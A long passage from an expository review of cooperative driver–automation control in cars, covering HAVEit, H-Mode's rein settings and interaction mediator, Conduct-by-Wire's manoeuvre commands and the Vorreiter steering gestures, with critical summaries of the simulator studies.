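HAVEit was therefore related to H-Mode but not a version of it. In their 2008 paper on cooperative control, Flemisch and colleagues listed the two separately as examples of research on highly automated vehicles. In the theatre, the one-dimensional H-Mode study had started with likely users, whereas HAVEit started with representatives of the manufacturers and suppliers and brought in outside users later. This probably helped the companies agree on a common design, but car developers are poor judges of what a newcomer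 will find obvious.

### Levels at the touch of a button

The driver chose the level of automation by pressing a button, according to DLR's *Highly automated driving at the touch of a button*. At the "assisted" level, the driver steered, and the wheel gave a warning if the car was about to leave its lane or the road, as DLR (2011) explained when the project ended. The semi-automated and highly automated levels were higher on DLR's spectrum.

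Flemisch and colleagues defined highly automated driving as driving in which the car could technically drive itself but is used so that the driver always remains "meaningfully involved". According to eeNews Europe's *Highly automated driving takes shape*, the driver remained fully responsible and had to monitor the system carefully at all times. The driver's duties were therefore close to those of someone using a Level 2 system today.

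The automation compared eleven manoeuvres to choose its next one. Nine combined slowing down, holding speed or accelerating with staying in the lane or moving left or right. The other two were stopping in the rightmost lane and braking to a standstill as hard as possible. One program discarded the riskiest manoeuvres, and another scored the rest for qualities such as speed, comfort and fuel consumption. Engineers could change the car's behaviour by weighting these qualities differently. With more weight on comfort, for example, it might stay behind a lorry that it would otherwise overtake. For reliability, the system combined these results with those of the separate method that Löper and Flemisch had described, which rated the manoeuvres that could follow the current one.

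The automation also had to plan every path so that the car could stop before the end of the area its sensors could see, in case there was a traffic jam just beyond it. If reaction delays are ignored, the highest speed this allows is

*v* = √(2*ad*)

where *a* is the rate of braking and *d* is the distance the sensors can see. The laser scanners on the test cars had a range of 150 metres. With moderate braking of 4 m/s², the car could travel at about 35 metres per second, or 125 km/h. If fog cut the range to 50 metres, the limit would be 72 km/h. A car that followed this rule could not be designed to ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speed, as the Ford in San Antonio was. It could still hit something that its sensors failed to detect.

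### Judging whether the driver is attentive

In HAVEit, the appropriate level of automation depended partly on the driver's state. The system assessed drowsiness and distraction separately. It used a camera to track the driver's gaze and eye movements. It also monitored her use of the wheel, pedals and in-car devices, and how well she kept her lane. Flemisch and colleagues considered steering and lane keeping the most promising of these indirect measures, because a drowsy driver's car wanders more from side to side.

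When the automation steers, lane keeping no longer shows whether the driver is alert, because the car can stay in the middle of its lane even if the driver is asleep. At the highest level of automation, the system therefore has to rely mostly on the camera, which can detect closed eyes or a glance at a phone but not whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it. On H-Mode's loose rein, a delayed or missing push from the driver in a bend could be an early sign of trouble.

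It is also unclear what the system should do when it detects that the driver is drowsy or distracted. Rauch, Kaussner and colleagues (2009), in *The importance of driver state assessment within highly automated vehicles*, proposed bringing such a driver back into the loop by selecting an appropriate level of automation. But drowsiness can be a reason to change the level in either direction. Suppose a driver is nodding off after an hour on an empty motorway. Switching to the assisted setting would give her something to do, which might wake her, but it would also hand the steering to someone half asleep. Leaving the automation on would keep the car in its lane but make it easier for her to fall asleep. A distracted driver is a simpler case, since a warning may be enough to make her look up.

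### Changing level, and what happens if nobody responds

The Mode Selection and Arbitration Unit, a part of the software, managed all changes of level. It combined the driver's inputs and the assessment of her state with information about the road and the vehicle, then worked out which levels were available and which was best. A display showed her the current level and the alternatives.

It is less clear how far the unit could overrule the driver. In one passage, Flemisch and colleagues write that it suggests or requests a level and activates the one the driver selects. In another, they write that it triggers a change whenever the current level is not the best one, and that the automation can switch levels off in an emergency or when some of its functions are reduced. The two descriptions are compatible if "triggering" a change usually means asking for it. Outsiders could not check the rules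 because the consortium's more detailed report on dividing the task, *HAVEit Deliverable D33.2* (Flemisch, Schieben and colleagues, 2009), was confidential.

HAVEit handed over control through what Schieben calls an "interlocked transition" or "handshake", in which one partner gives up control only after the other has confirmed taking it. The driver keeps control until the car confirms, which guards against the mistaken handovers that were possible with the early touch vocabulary. In the other direction, the car keeps driving until the driver has responded. The method works only if the automation detects that it is reaching its limits and can keep driving in the meantime, so it does not work when the automation fails without warning.

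Ordinary pedals also made the driver's intention unclear. A driver who presses the accelerator in a highly automated car may want to go faster for a moment, take over speed control while the car continues to steer, or take over completely. HAVEit's partners examined alternative prototypes in workshops and a simulator study so that their vehicles would all respond to such actions in the same way.

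If the car needed the driver to take over, it first tried to get her attention with sounds and visual alarms. It then checked whether her hands were on the wheel and she was paying attention. If she did not react, it carried out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", bringing itself to a safe stop. The 2003 proposal had called for this kind of behaviour.

Whether the stop is safe depends on where the car stops. Of the automation's eleven manoeuvres, the safe one was to stop in the rightmost lane, which on a motorway may still be full of fast traffic. The BlueCruise crashes show how dangerous that can be. Stopping is better than continuing with an unconscious driver and failing automation, but it is a poor response to a driver who only missed an alarm.

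### Sixteen drivers on a simulated motorway

The first HAVEit experiment on changes of control took place in a driving simulator at WIVW, a traffic research institute in Würzburg. Of the 16 participants, eight drove manually and eight used highly automated driving, in which the car controlled both speed and steering. Participants drove for 50 minutes on a two-lane motorway, and for most of that time the automated car followed another vehicle. Occasionally, the road or traffic changed in a way the system could not handle, and the driver had to take over.

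Flemisch and colleagues reported no essential problems when drivers took over at the system's request. Drivers responded especially quickly when they knew the system's limits and could see one approaching. They reacted later than manual drivers to sudden events that the system had not detected. The researchers observed no critical situations caused by takeovers, and drivers seemed to drive as well afterwards as those who had driven manually throughout.

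These results look much better than those of the fully automated group in the Braunschweig side-stick experiment, but that group lost the automation in the middle of a bend, while the HAVEit drivers often had a request or a visible change in the road to prepare them. Eight people are too few to rule out a serious problem. If 30% of drivers would get into difficulty during a takeover, a group of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. The late reactions to undetected events are more worrying, because the car cannot prompt the driver to take over when it has not detected the event. Flemisch and colleagues described their results as "very preliminary" and gave no reaction times. The consortium also kept confidential its report on transition testing, Flemisch, Rauch and colleagues' *HAVEit Deliverable D33.1* (2009).

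After supervising the system for most of an hour, the drivers found it comfortable, easy to use and easy to understand. However, they complained that its limits meant they still had to pay attention. If they had to do that, they would rather drive than watch for the moments when they had to take over, and they knew they might become drowsy. Bainbridge had made a similar argument based on industrial plants.

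Flemisch and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either the car did too much and involved the driver too little, or it was not reliable enough and demanded too much of the driver's attention. H-Mode can address the first problem by giving the driver more to do, while a fully driverless car would address the second. The Joint System team's next version involved the driver more and had more robust automation. Flemisch and colleagues called the results promising and cited a 2010 project report edited by Flemisch and Schieben, but their overview included no figures from it.

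The experiment provides little evidence about the touch signals that HAVEit took from H-Mode, because the participants rated visual and acoustic feedback. They thought the sounds were more necessary than the display, which some did not notice.

### The demonstration vehicles

The Joint System team developed its prototype in DLR's FASCar while preparing a second car with a new steer-by-wire system. HAVEit's *Components (including steer-by-wire) available, installed and working* (2010) describes the second car, in which one motor turned the front wheels and another, just below the steering wheel, produced the forces the driver felt. A safety clutch between them could disconnect the steering wheel from the steering column. The automation could then, in principle, turn the front wheels by one amount and move the driver's hands by another, or not at all.

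Sensing was less advanced at that stage. The software for combining data from the laser scanners and camera was still under development, so the engineers could bypass it with precise satellite positioning and a stored artificial environment. This is a reasonable way to tune steering and speed control, but it cannot show whether the car would recognise a real obstacle. About a year before the project ended, Temme, Hesse and colleagues (2010) reported in *EU-project HAVEit Deliverable D41.3* that the partners had tested the Joint System in the FASCar that year.

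HAVEit presented seven vehicles in Borås, Sweden, and on a nearby Volvo test track in June 2011. eeNews Europe's *HAVEit project proves series maturity of automatic driving* lists a system that steered a car through motorway roadworks, one that overtook at the push of a button, and one that slowed a truck as it approached a traffic jam. A press release reproduced as Volkswagen's *Continental Achieves Highly-Automated Driving Using Production-Ready Technologies* (2011) describes another demonstrator, built by Continental, that kept its speed, distance and lane while a camera monitored the driver's attention.

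Volkswagen showed its Temporary Auto Pilot, which could drive at up to 130 km/h on motorways. The company called the car's operation "semi-automatic" because the driver monitored it, but the word has a different meaning on DLR's scale. Autozine's *Volkswagen presents Temporary Auto Pilot* (2011) quotes the company's head of research calling the day's achievement a milestone towards "accident-free car driving". A test-track demonstration is good evidence that the technology works under suitable conditions, but it cannot show how often ordinary drivers would crash.

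DLR also used the FASCar in CityMobil, an EU project on automated transport in towns. *Who is in control?* describes car and simulator tests of transferring control between driver and automation on an "eLane", a lane set aside or equipped for automated driving. Participants accepted the automation well and handled it better with practice, but the tests revealed some difficulties in designing the transfers. The shared car and research topic do not by themselves make CityMobil an application of H-Mode.

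### Which parts of the horse remained

| Aspect | H-Mode with a side stick | HAVEit |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | One active stick for steering and speed | A steering wheel and accelerator pedal with motors |
| Signals | Mainly ticks, vibrations and forces | Similar touch signals, with sounds and a display of the automation level |
| Changing level | By touch, including the strength of the driver's grip in Munich's work | By button, with confirmation from the other side |
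| Driver's share at the higher level | Some force in bends and when accelerating | None in the version tested with 16 drivers |
| Checking the driver's involvement | Through her hand on the stick | Through a camera, her driving and a check for hands on the wheel |

Replacing the stick with a wheel was a small change, as DLR's own wheel-and-pedal version of H-Mode shows. The button was a bigger change, but it made sense because drivers already turned existing functions such as adaptive cruise control on and off with buttons. Schieben names combining higher automation with these functions as one of the project's main design challenges.

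The largest loss was the driver's small but necessary share of the steering, which was meant to keep her involved and could also show whether she was. Once the HAVEit car steered fully by itself, its designers needed a camera and a series of alarms to partly replace it. These can detect an inattentive driver, but they leave her with nothing to do, which the participants in Würzburg had complained about.

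## How the interaction mediator settles disagreements between driver and automation

When a driver and an automated car have different plans, a compromise can be worse than either plan. If they only want different gaps to the vehicle ahead, as in the one-dimensional study, they can settle on a gap in between. But if one wants to go left at a fork in the road and the other wants to go right, steering between the two would take the car into the crash barrier. H-Mode's designers used the term "arbitration" for a structured negotiation that ends, in good time, with one clear decision.

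*Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes* (Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, 2014) described software for settling disagreements between driver and automation, called an interaction mediator. Flemisch, by then at RWTH Aachen University, was one of the paper's four authors. The prototype still communicated mainly by touch, through an active side stick or a wheel and accelerator pedal. It also had a touchscreen and a head-up display that showed the car's planned path as if it lay on the road ahead.

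### Three reins and how to change between them

Besides tight rein and loose rein, the prototype had a third setting, secured rein, in which the automation does all the driving for a time. The name refers to a rider who lays the reins down or fastens them to the saddle. The three settings differ as follows:

| | Tight rein | Loose rein | Secured rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Mostly the driver, with light assisting forces | Mostly the automation | The automation |
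| Choice of manoeuvre | The driver, simply by driving | The driver, by a brief steering, accelerating or braking movement | The automation, including overtaking if it has enough reliable information |
| Adjusting the path | The automation infers what the driver is aiming for and helps her reach it | The driver changes the car's position in the lane, its speed or its gap through the stick | The driver can change only the speed, on the touchscreen |
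| Grip that selects it | Tight | Loose | Hands off |
| Colour of the displayed path | Light grey | Blue | Dark violet |

Secured rein departs from the 2003 proposal, in which the rider always keeps physical contact with the horse. But it meets a demand from earlier participants, who had expected loose rein to free them for activities like working on a laptop. A separate setting for those activities lets loose rein remain for people who are taking part in the driving.

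The drawback of secured rein is that the driver is out of the loop and faces all the problems that Bainbridge described when taking back control. Baltzer and colleagues therefore tied secured rein to a "secure lane", for example a certified stretch of road without unexpected roadworks. The idea resembles CityMobil's eLane.

Loose rein had changed too. In the Braunschweig simulator, drivers had to add some force in every bend. The 2014 paper describes the driver as choosing manoeuvres and adjusting the path, and does not mention her having to apply force in bends. A driver content with the car's path might therefore do little more than rest her hand on the stick.

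The driver can change settings by pressing a button on the touchscreen or changing her grip on the stick. Pressure sensors in the stick measure how firmly she holds it, and separate sensors detect whether she is touching it at all. Grip changes, which the designers called fluid transitions, affect the settings only after she has switched this feature on.

The grip needed to enter a setting differs from the grip needed to stay in it. For example, tight rein might start when the driver squeezes with 30 newtons and end only when she relaxes below 20 (these numbers are invented). She can drive on tight rein at a comfortable 25 newtons without small variations in her grip switching the car back and forth. This is a sensible answer to the earlier problem of where to set the threshold for a firm grip, though people with weak hands might still need different thresholds.

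In an emergency, the driver can also take back a large share of control at once by steering, braking or accelerating hard against the automation.

### The four units

The mediator consists of four units. The Mode Selection and Arbitration Unit, an extended version of the one in HAVEit, selects the rein setting based on the driver's inputs, her state, and what the automation can handle. Unlike in HAVEit, the driver's inputs include her grip. The other three units depend on the rein setting because it determines how much influence the driver has.

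The designers built the interaction mediator as a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and has explicit conditions for moving between them. This should prevent moments when nobody is driving, or when the driver and the automation both act as if they are in control. Besides the three reins, the mediator has states for emergency braking, a minimum risk manoeuvre and failure.

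The driver has the main authority to start a change in the degree of automation. According to the paper's text, the automation starts a change only to lower that degree, when the situation exceeds its abilities. The paper's diagram also includes changes that start when the driver is distracted or drowsy. These are harder to justify if they give her more of the driving, for the reasons HAVEit's designers had to consider.

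If the driver presses the tight-rein button while her hands are off the stick, the mediator warns her and delays the change until she takes hold. During a change from tight to loose rein, arrows appear on the touchscreen and the stick vibrates, slowly at first and then faster, with a short burst at the end. If either side aborts the change, the arrows retreat. If the secure lane is about to end while the driver's hands are off the stick, the car uses a sound and a visual request because she could not feel a vibration.

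The Manoeuvre Selection and Arbitration Unit selects the car's next manoeuvre. As in HAVEit, the automation scores the manoeuvres possible in the current situation. On secured rein, the unit normally selects the highest-scoring manoeuvre. On loose rein, it selects the manoeuvre that best fits the driver's stick movement, so a push to the left becomes "change to left lane". On tight rein, it mostly infers that the driver is following the lane or another vehicle, and supports that.

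Scoring every manoeuvre leaves more room for agreement than naming only the best one. Kelsch and colleagues explained that in the earlier Braunschweig version, the arbiter had access to the automation's preferred manoeuvre and the less preferred ones it could also carry out. If the automation's preferred manoeuvre is to stay behind a lorry but it could also overtake safely, it can accept the driver's wish to overtake without any real conflict.

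The Trajectory Adaption and Arbitration Unit turns the selected manoeuvre into an exact path and speed by combining the automation's paths with the driver's adjustments. For example, a driver on loose rein who feels too close to the lorries on her right can nudge the stick to the left, and the car will drive slightly left of the lane's centre. The head-up display shows the resulting path in the colour of the current setting.

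Finally, the "coupling valve" merges the driver's and the automation's commands into the single command that moves the car. The name compares control to hydraulic pressure, which a valve can let through or shut off. How much of each side's command gets through depends on the current rein and on how dangerous the situation is. Baltzer and colleagues published no formula for the merging. Their only numerical example is an assisted setting in which the automation supplies 30% of the necessary steering angle and the driver supplies the rest. On loose rein the shares are "nearly mirrored", and on secured rein the driver's share is zero.

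In danger, the mediator can cut off the driver's influence in any rein mode. As in the earlier Braunschweig function for approaching slower vehicles, the touch signals become more urgent and, if the driver does nothing to improve the situation, the automation disconnects her controls and brakes or swerves by itself. If she steers towards the path the automation has selected, she regains influence step by step. NASA's aircraft version instead limited the automation's force so that the pilot could always overpower it.

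### A push towards an occupied lane

Baltzer and colleagues' rules for choosing manoeuvres and avoiding collisions indicate roughly what would happen if a driver tried to change into an occupied lane, though they did not describe this case. Suppose a driver on loose rein is following a lorry in the middle lane of a motorway. She pushes the stick left to overtake, but the automation has detected a car in the left lane, in her blind spot.

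The driver is holding the stick loosely and has not pressed any button, so the mode unit leaves the car on loose rein. The manoeuvre unit treats her push as a request to change lanes. Because the left lane is occupied, a lane change should either be missing from the list of possible manoeuvres or have a very low score, and following the lorry should score highest. The trajectory unit therefore keeps the path behind the lorry. It might also treat a gentle push as a request to drive further left within the lane, and move the car over a little.

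At the coupling valve, the automation has the larger share of control. The driver feels the stick resist, and her push has little effect on the car. The blue path on the head-up display still leads straight ahead, which shows her that the automation has not accepted the lane change, but she may have to look over her shoulder to find out why.

If the driver relaxes, the disagreement ends. If she keeps pushing and the car moves towards the vehicle beside it, she should feel double ticks, then vibration and a stronger force to the right. In the last stage, the stick no longer steers the car, and the automation keeps the car away from the other vehicle.

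The automation should yield once the other car has passed and the lane change is possible. The displayed path then swings to the left and the resistance disappears. The automation should also yield if the left lane was free all along and merely slower, because the driver chooses the manoeuvres on loose rein and the automation's preference is not a sufficient reason to stop her.

She could also squeeze the stick to change to tight rein, where the ordinary assisting forces are weak. That would help if the automation had wrongly identified what she wanted to do. It would not let her steer into the other car, because the collision-avoidance sequence also works on tight rein.

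Two of the mediator's rules can conflict when the driver is right and the automation is wrong. Suppose a wheel falls off the lorry and the driver swerves hard left to avoid it, but the automation has mistaken a cloud of spray in the left lane for a car. The rule for emergency overrides would return a large share of control to her, while the rule for collision avoidance would have the automation disconnect her. The 2014 paper does not specify which rule takes priority, though this could determine whether she hits the wheel.

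The 1968 Vienna Convention requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, at all times. *Arbitration between Driver and Automation*, a 2012 presentation by DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems, contrasted this requirement with the growing ability to automate driving. Disconnecting the driver's stick, even for a few seconds, is hard to reconcile with the convention's wording.

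Drivers may accept the car taking control in some circumstances. Heesen and colleagues asked their six participants what they would expect the car to do if they failed to react to an obstacle. On tight rein, five expected it to carry out an emergency manoeuvre. On loose rein, all six did, but three expected it to brake and three expected it to swerve, so a driver who expects the car to act might still be surprised by what it does. The question also concerned only a driver who does nothing, and people may feel differently about a car that disconnects them while they are steering.

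### What 20 drivers thought of it

Baltzer and colleagues tested the mediator in a driving simulator with ten women and ten men, aged 19 to 34. The participants drove with a grip-sensitive side stick on a three-lane motorway with other traffic. In each two-hour session, participants completed a questionnaire and worked with the theatre technique. They then drove and assessed the prototype in two stages, with ten minutes of training in between, and gave ratings on seven-point scales.

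Participants found loose rein the most comfortable way of sharing control, giving it an average rating of 6.1. The researchers had not expected this. Judging by participants' comments while driving, they seemed to feel safer than on tight rein and to enjoy having more to do than on secured rein. This is encouraging for H-Mode, since loose rein is the setting that differs most from ordinary driving and from full automation. However, the ratings measure only comfort, and a comfortable driver may still be slow to take over.

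Participants rated the steering during lane changes at 5.6. They also thought that changes between settings came at about the right time, averaging 4.0 on a scale from "too late" to "too early". The paper's conclusion that the transitions had "been proven to be robust" is too strong for ratings from a single simulator study without a comparison system.

The result for mode awareness is only partly reassuring. On average, participants agreed that they had known which setting they were driving in (5.35 out of 7), but the standard deviation was 1.93. With 20 participants, a spread that wide means at least two gave ratings below the midpoint. The participants were young and had just been trained, in a session devoted to the three settings. Participants also rated their own awareness, with no check on whether they were right, and a driver may feel certain about the current setting but be wrong.

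None of the published ratings concerns a serious disagreement between driver and automation. The researchers listed for further experiments both the scheme for disconnecting the driver near another vehicle and the speed of changes between settings. The study therefore supports the mediator's everyday use much better than its handling of conflict.

### Estimating cooperation from the steering wheel

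A system can also detect a disagreement from the forces on the steering wheel, without comparing plans. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, multiplied the turning force from each side by the car's sideways speed and averaged the product over a short period. The result is positive for a side that has been pushing in the direction the car is moving, and negative for one that has been pushing against it. If the driver's value is positive and the system's is negative, she is overcoming its resistance, probably to change lanes. The system then gradually weakens its assistance, and at 30% of the normal strength it adopts the next lane as its target. The researchers tested this in two simulated scenarios, each with five men aged 22 or 23, on a straight road at 60 km/h. The car's typical distance from the middle of the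 lane was about 34 centimetres without assistance, compared with 22 in one scenario and 19 in the other with it. When overtaking took longer, however, the drivers' peak steering force averaged 2.3 newton-metres with assistance and 1.8 without, so they may have had to push somewhat harder before the system gave way. The method also does not check whether the new lane is free, so it would yield to the driver in the earlier example as she pulled out into the other car.

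### Where a mediator can go wrong

Both designs have to infer a driver's intention from her hand movements, and the same movement can have several causes. A push to the left may be the start of an overtaking manoeuvre, a request for more space or an attempt to avoid a pothole. H-Mode's mediator shows its interpretation on the head-up display so that the driver can correct it, but a driver avoiding a pothole will be looking at the road rather than the display. When the assistance is leading in the Japanese system, the force at the wheel is not enough to determine whether the driver is letting it guide her or resisting it. That would require measuring the force of her muscles.

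Designers could find some misunderstandings between driver and automation before the car is built. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) starts with a psychological simulation of a driver and derives a simpler model of the driver's possible behaviour. A program then treats the drive as a game between driver and automation, and searches for a strategy that lets the automation avoid every unsafe state whatever the modelled driver does. If it finds none, the designers have to give the automation better information about the driver or more ways to act. The search could expose a gap such as the missing priority between override and disconnection. However, the guarantee covers only behaviour that the model includes, and so far the researchers have tried the method on a simplified scenario with a simulated driver.

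The driver can also misread the situation if she is unsure which rein is active. A push to the left steers the car directly on tight rein but requests a manoeuvre on loose rein. The grip controls can be switched off, and a driver who has forgotten that they are off may squeeze the stick in alarm, expect to be in charge, and still be on loose rein. Vibration is also ambiguous, since the stick vibrates both during a change of setting and in danger. Both could happen at once if an alarmed driver tightens her grip near an obstacle. The colour of the path could resolve the confusion, but only if she has time to look at it and remembers what the colours mean.

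Even a mediator that interprets the driver and the automation correctly can negotiate too much. Baltzer and colleagues warned that drivers may ignore signals that come too early, while late ones may not prevent an accident. In Kelsch and colleagues' test, participants distracted by secondary tasks still resolved 14 of 18 situations of low or medium urgency before the car's sequence of signals began, which suggests that earlier signals would often have been unnecessary.

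Conflicts over speed and direction can also depend on each other. Weßel, Schreck and colleagues found this when they filmed couples walking hand in hand or arm in arm, and interviewed them after noticing a conflict over where to go or how fast. The same would be true on the motorway, where a driver who may not overtake a lorry also has to accept its speed. The study used the several ways in which couples settle such conflicts as a model for signals between driver and car. However, couples can stop and talk, while a driver can rarely stop on a motorway to settle a conflict with the car.

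Later designers faced disputes about who should be driving as well as where the car should go. Shan (2021), in *Human-Machine Interaction Design for NEGOTIATION in Highly Automated Vehicles*, expected such disputes to become more common on the way to full automation. Shan's thesis was connected with Mediator, an EU project on systems that mediate between drivers and automation. The project's final design report, MEDIATOR (2023), has a chapter on negotiation conflicts that includes force feedback. Under the report's requirements, the system takes account of the driver's preferences so that people will accept it, but not at the expense of safety. It also predicts the near future so that it can announce a transfer of control in time. A driver who learns a few minutes ahead that the secure lane is ending can put her laptop away and take hold of the stick, so there is much less cause for disagreement.

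## Commanding manoeuvres instead of steering, in Conduct-by-Wire and with steering gestures

On loose rein, a driver can push the stick left to request a lane change, and H-Mode's mediator has to recognise the request from the movement of her hand. Two German projects designed controls that let the driver command a manoeuvre more directly and leave all the steering to the car. Conduct-by-Wire, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, was developed alongside H-Mode but did not use the horse as its model. The Vorreiter project, whose leaders included Flemisch, derived its steering gestures from the H-Metaphor.

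### What the driver commands in Conduct-by-Wire

Conduct-by-Wire began as a response to the growing number of assistance systems in cars. Each had its own controls and display, and the driver had to work out what they were doing together. Franz's (2014) dissertation on the interface, *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen*, gives the example of a driver who starts to pull out on a motorway with a car in her blind spot, just as the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Two systems give her urgent warnings at once.

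Conduct-by-Wire combines these systems into one and moves the driver's work from the control level to the guidance level. She gives a command such as "change to the left lane", and the car carries it out without her having to adjust the wheel and pedals continuously. According to TU Darmstadt, the first project ran from April 2008 to April 2010 and examined motorway driving. A second project extended the concept to country roads and towns.

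To find out which manoeuvres drivers have in mind, the researchers showed people videos filmed from the driver's point of view and asked them to name each decision the driver made. This produced a short list of commands: go straight on, change lane left or right, and turn left or right. People also expected the car to follow the road after each manoeuvre and to brake, wait and move off again without being told. The driver can also adjust three settings: the desired speed, the time gap to the vehicle ahead (between 1 and 2.5 seconds), and the car's position in its lane. The position can shift by up to 20% of the lane's width to either side, or 70 centimetres in a 3.5-metre lane.

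The automation finds the lanes around the car and calculates a comfortable path along each. It discards illegal paths, such as one that leads the wrong way up a one-way street, and adds speed limits, right of way and stopping points to the rest. It then assigns each remaining path to a manoeuvre on the list, so the driver can choose only manoeuvres that the lanes and traffic rules allow. Once she has chosen, the automation steers, accelerates and brakes. She still has to watch for mistakes and correct them, and she can intervene at any time by braking or turning the wheel.

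### When the driver does not choose, or chooses too soon

A car approaching a fork cannot wait indefinitely for a command, and stopping on a motorway would be dangerous. Conduct-by-Wire therefore has rules for choosing a default path:

- On a road with priority, the car follows that road.
- Elsewhere, it goes straight on if it can.
- If no path leads straight on, it stops in a town. On a country road or motorway, it takes the path furthest to the right.
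- If its lane divides into several, it takes the leftmost in a town, where the designers assumed that the right lane is more often blocked, and the rightmost elsewhere.

A driver who gives no command at a Y-shaped motorway fork may therefore take the wrong motorway but will not hit the barrier between the two. If a pilot did not respond before landing, NASA's aircraft treated this as a refusal and climbed away. A car at a fork has no equally safe alternative, so a predictable default is probably the best its designers can offer. However, this default lets a driver who has stopped paying attention travel a long way before anything reveals the inattention.

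The opposite problem arises when the driver gives a command that the car cannot carry out yet. If she asks for a lane change while other cars occupy the target lane, the automation checks for a gap for up to ten seconds. It changes lane if one appears and otherwise drops the request and stays in its lane. Schreiber, whose earlier dissertation set this period, assumed that a driver would still remember her request after ten seconds. She probably would, but at 120 km/h the car covers about 330 metres in that time, and she may no longer want to overtake when it pulls out.

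The first version that Franz tested did not show the driver that the car was waiting, which led to several misunderstandings about the current manoeuvre. In the next version, the head-up display showed a red line over the lane marking, and the line began to blink after seven seconds. With continuous touch, the driver would feel such a delay as resistance in her hand. She has no such feedback after giving a command, so the designers had to show the delay visually.

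### Three ways to give a command

The first interface was a touchscreen in the middle of the steering wheel, mounted so that it stayed upright when the wheel turned. It showed nine manoeuvres as icons, with the unavailable ones greyed out, and vibrated when touched. Three of the manoeuvres were not on the basic list: parking, braking to a chosen point and pulling over to the right.

In an earlier simulator study, 41 people drove a 120-kilometre stretch of motorway both with this screen and with ordinary controls. They changed lanes about 14% less often with Conduct-by-Wire (2,636 times, compared with 3,068). They looked at the input device considerably more with Conduct-by-Wire, but the time they spent looking at the road and mirror did not differ significantly. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, they gave Conduct-by-Wire 75 and ordinary driving 70, also not a significant difference.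 This is respectable for an interface that nobody had used before, and it suggests that people can drive by manoeuvre on a motorway.

Some participants nevertheless said that they would use the system only to a limited extent or not at all. When the researchers asked two discussion groups and 118 people online when they would use it, they mostly named routine trips and journeys on which they were tired or distracted, such as driving home from a party at night. Conduct-by-Wire still needed the driver to supervise it, and drivers are least fit to do so on such journeys.

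Franz then compared the touchscreen with gestures on a touchpad in the driver's right armrest. The driver drew the shape of the manoeuvre with one finger, such as an S-curve for a lane change, while the head-up display showed the available shapes. Twenty-nine people drove 18 kilometres of simulated motorway with each interface and with ordinary controls. Eye-tracking results were available for 15 of them.

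| Measure | Ordinary controls | Touchpad gestures | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the road | 88.4% | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Share of time looking at the input device | 0.07% | 0.34% | 7.4% |
| Glances at the input device, per driver | 0.5 | 3.5 | 37.5 |
| Commands the system failed to recognise | Does not apply | 27% | None |

Every driver looked at the touchscreen for longer than 1.5 seconds at least once, and the longest glance lasted 14 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 400 metres in 14 seconds. The touchpad largely solved this problem, but the software missed more than a quarter of the gestures. Franz attributed many of these failures to the home-made pad, which needed firm pressure. The software also once misread a gesture for a lane change to the right as one to the left, which is a much worse error than missing it. Fourteen participants preferred the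 touchscreen and fifteen the touchpad.

The third interface, pieDrive, kept the touchpad but replaced the drawn shapes with a menu. The head-up display shows a half-circle with a slice for each available manoeuvre. Wherever the driver puts her finger on the pad, an invisible copy of the menu forms around it. When she slides her finger towards "change lane left", that slice lights up and a dashed line on the road shows where the car would go. She gives the command by lifting her finger, or cancels it by sliding back to the starting point before she lifts. The software only has to register which slice the finger is in, so there is less room for misinterpretation.

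Giving commands this way can still distract drivers, although TU Darmstadt describes it as "distraction-free". In a second comparison with 50 participants, the 22 with usable eye-tracking data spent 17.5% of their time looking at the part of the head-up display with the menu and settings. This is better than looking down at a screen because the road is visible behind the display, but a driver reading a menu may not notice brake lights ahead. Overall, pieDrive did best on the motorway. In a longer study, Franz found that a version for towns and country roads largely met his requirements.

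The technology was still under development, so all these studies took place in a simulator with automation that could perform every manoeuvre on the list. Franz did no safety analysis, did not measure workload, and left out the changes between manual and manoeuvre-based driving. His results therefore help explain how to give a car commands, but offer little evidence about whether drivers will notice when the car gets a command wrong.

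### Guidance, or guidance and control

Flemisch and colleagues compared Conduct-by-Wire and H-Mode within one framework in *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (Ergonomics, 2014). In Conduct-by-Wire, driver and automation cooperate mainly on guidance, and the driver delegates manoeuvres through a special interface, whereas in H-Mode they cooperate on both guidance and control, through a control that gives the driver force feedback.

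A driver who has asked for a lane change may find that the car is moving over too close to a lorry. With H-Mode, she can press on the stick to shift the path slightly while the manoeuvre continues. With Conduct-by-Wire, she can change the car's position in the lane by a fixed step, give another command, or take hold of the wheel, which ends the automation's steering. Conduct-by-Wire leaves her less to do most of the time but gives her fewer ways to correct the car gently.

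According to the article, pilot studies of both concepts showed good performance and acceptance. The 41-person motorway study of Conduct-by-Wire and the ratings of H-Mode from ten drivers in Braunschweig fit this description. These results do not show which concept is better, because the groups drove different routes with different controls and neither study compared the two concepts.

Flemisch and colleagues present the H-Metaphor and Conduct-by-Wire as derived from their framework and use them to test it. But the H-Metaphor dates from 2003 and Conduct-by-Wire from around 2006, so the researchers already knew both when they worked out the framework, and it is unsurprising that both fit. The framework's distinction between the levels is more useful, because it explains why a car could have both kinds of interface at once.

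### From the horse to steering gestures

A rider also gives commands, such as the double squeeze used to ask for a trot. Herzberger, Usai and colleagues applied this kind of command to cars in the Vorreiter project, as described in *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (2022). The name is German for someone who rides ahead, or a pioneer. RWTH Aachen University, research institutes in Stuttgart, a Berlin university and the supplier Valeo started the project in 2016.

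They wanted gestures that would suit novice, frequent, elderly and disabled drivers. Someone with weak arms or limited arm movement may struggle to turn the wheel through a junction but still be able to nudge it. The project also looked at whether such a system could help people with disabilities get a driving licence. For these drivers the alternative may be not driving at all, which is a stronger reason for manoeuvre commands than convenience.

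Each gesture is a small part of the movement the driver wants from the car, whether forwards, backwards, left or right. The project made two sets of gestures. In the push and twist set, the driver briefly pushes or twists the wheel. In the swipe set, she strokes its rim, which Valeo divided into touch-sensitive zones. Lights along the rim show what the car has registered and which mode it is in.

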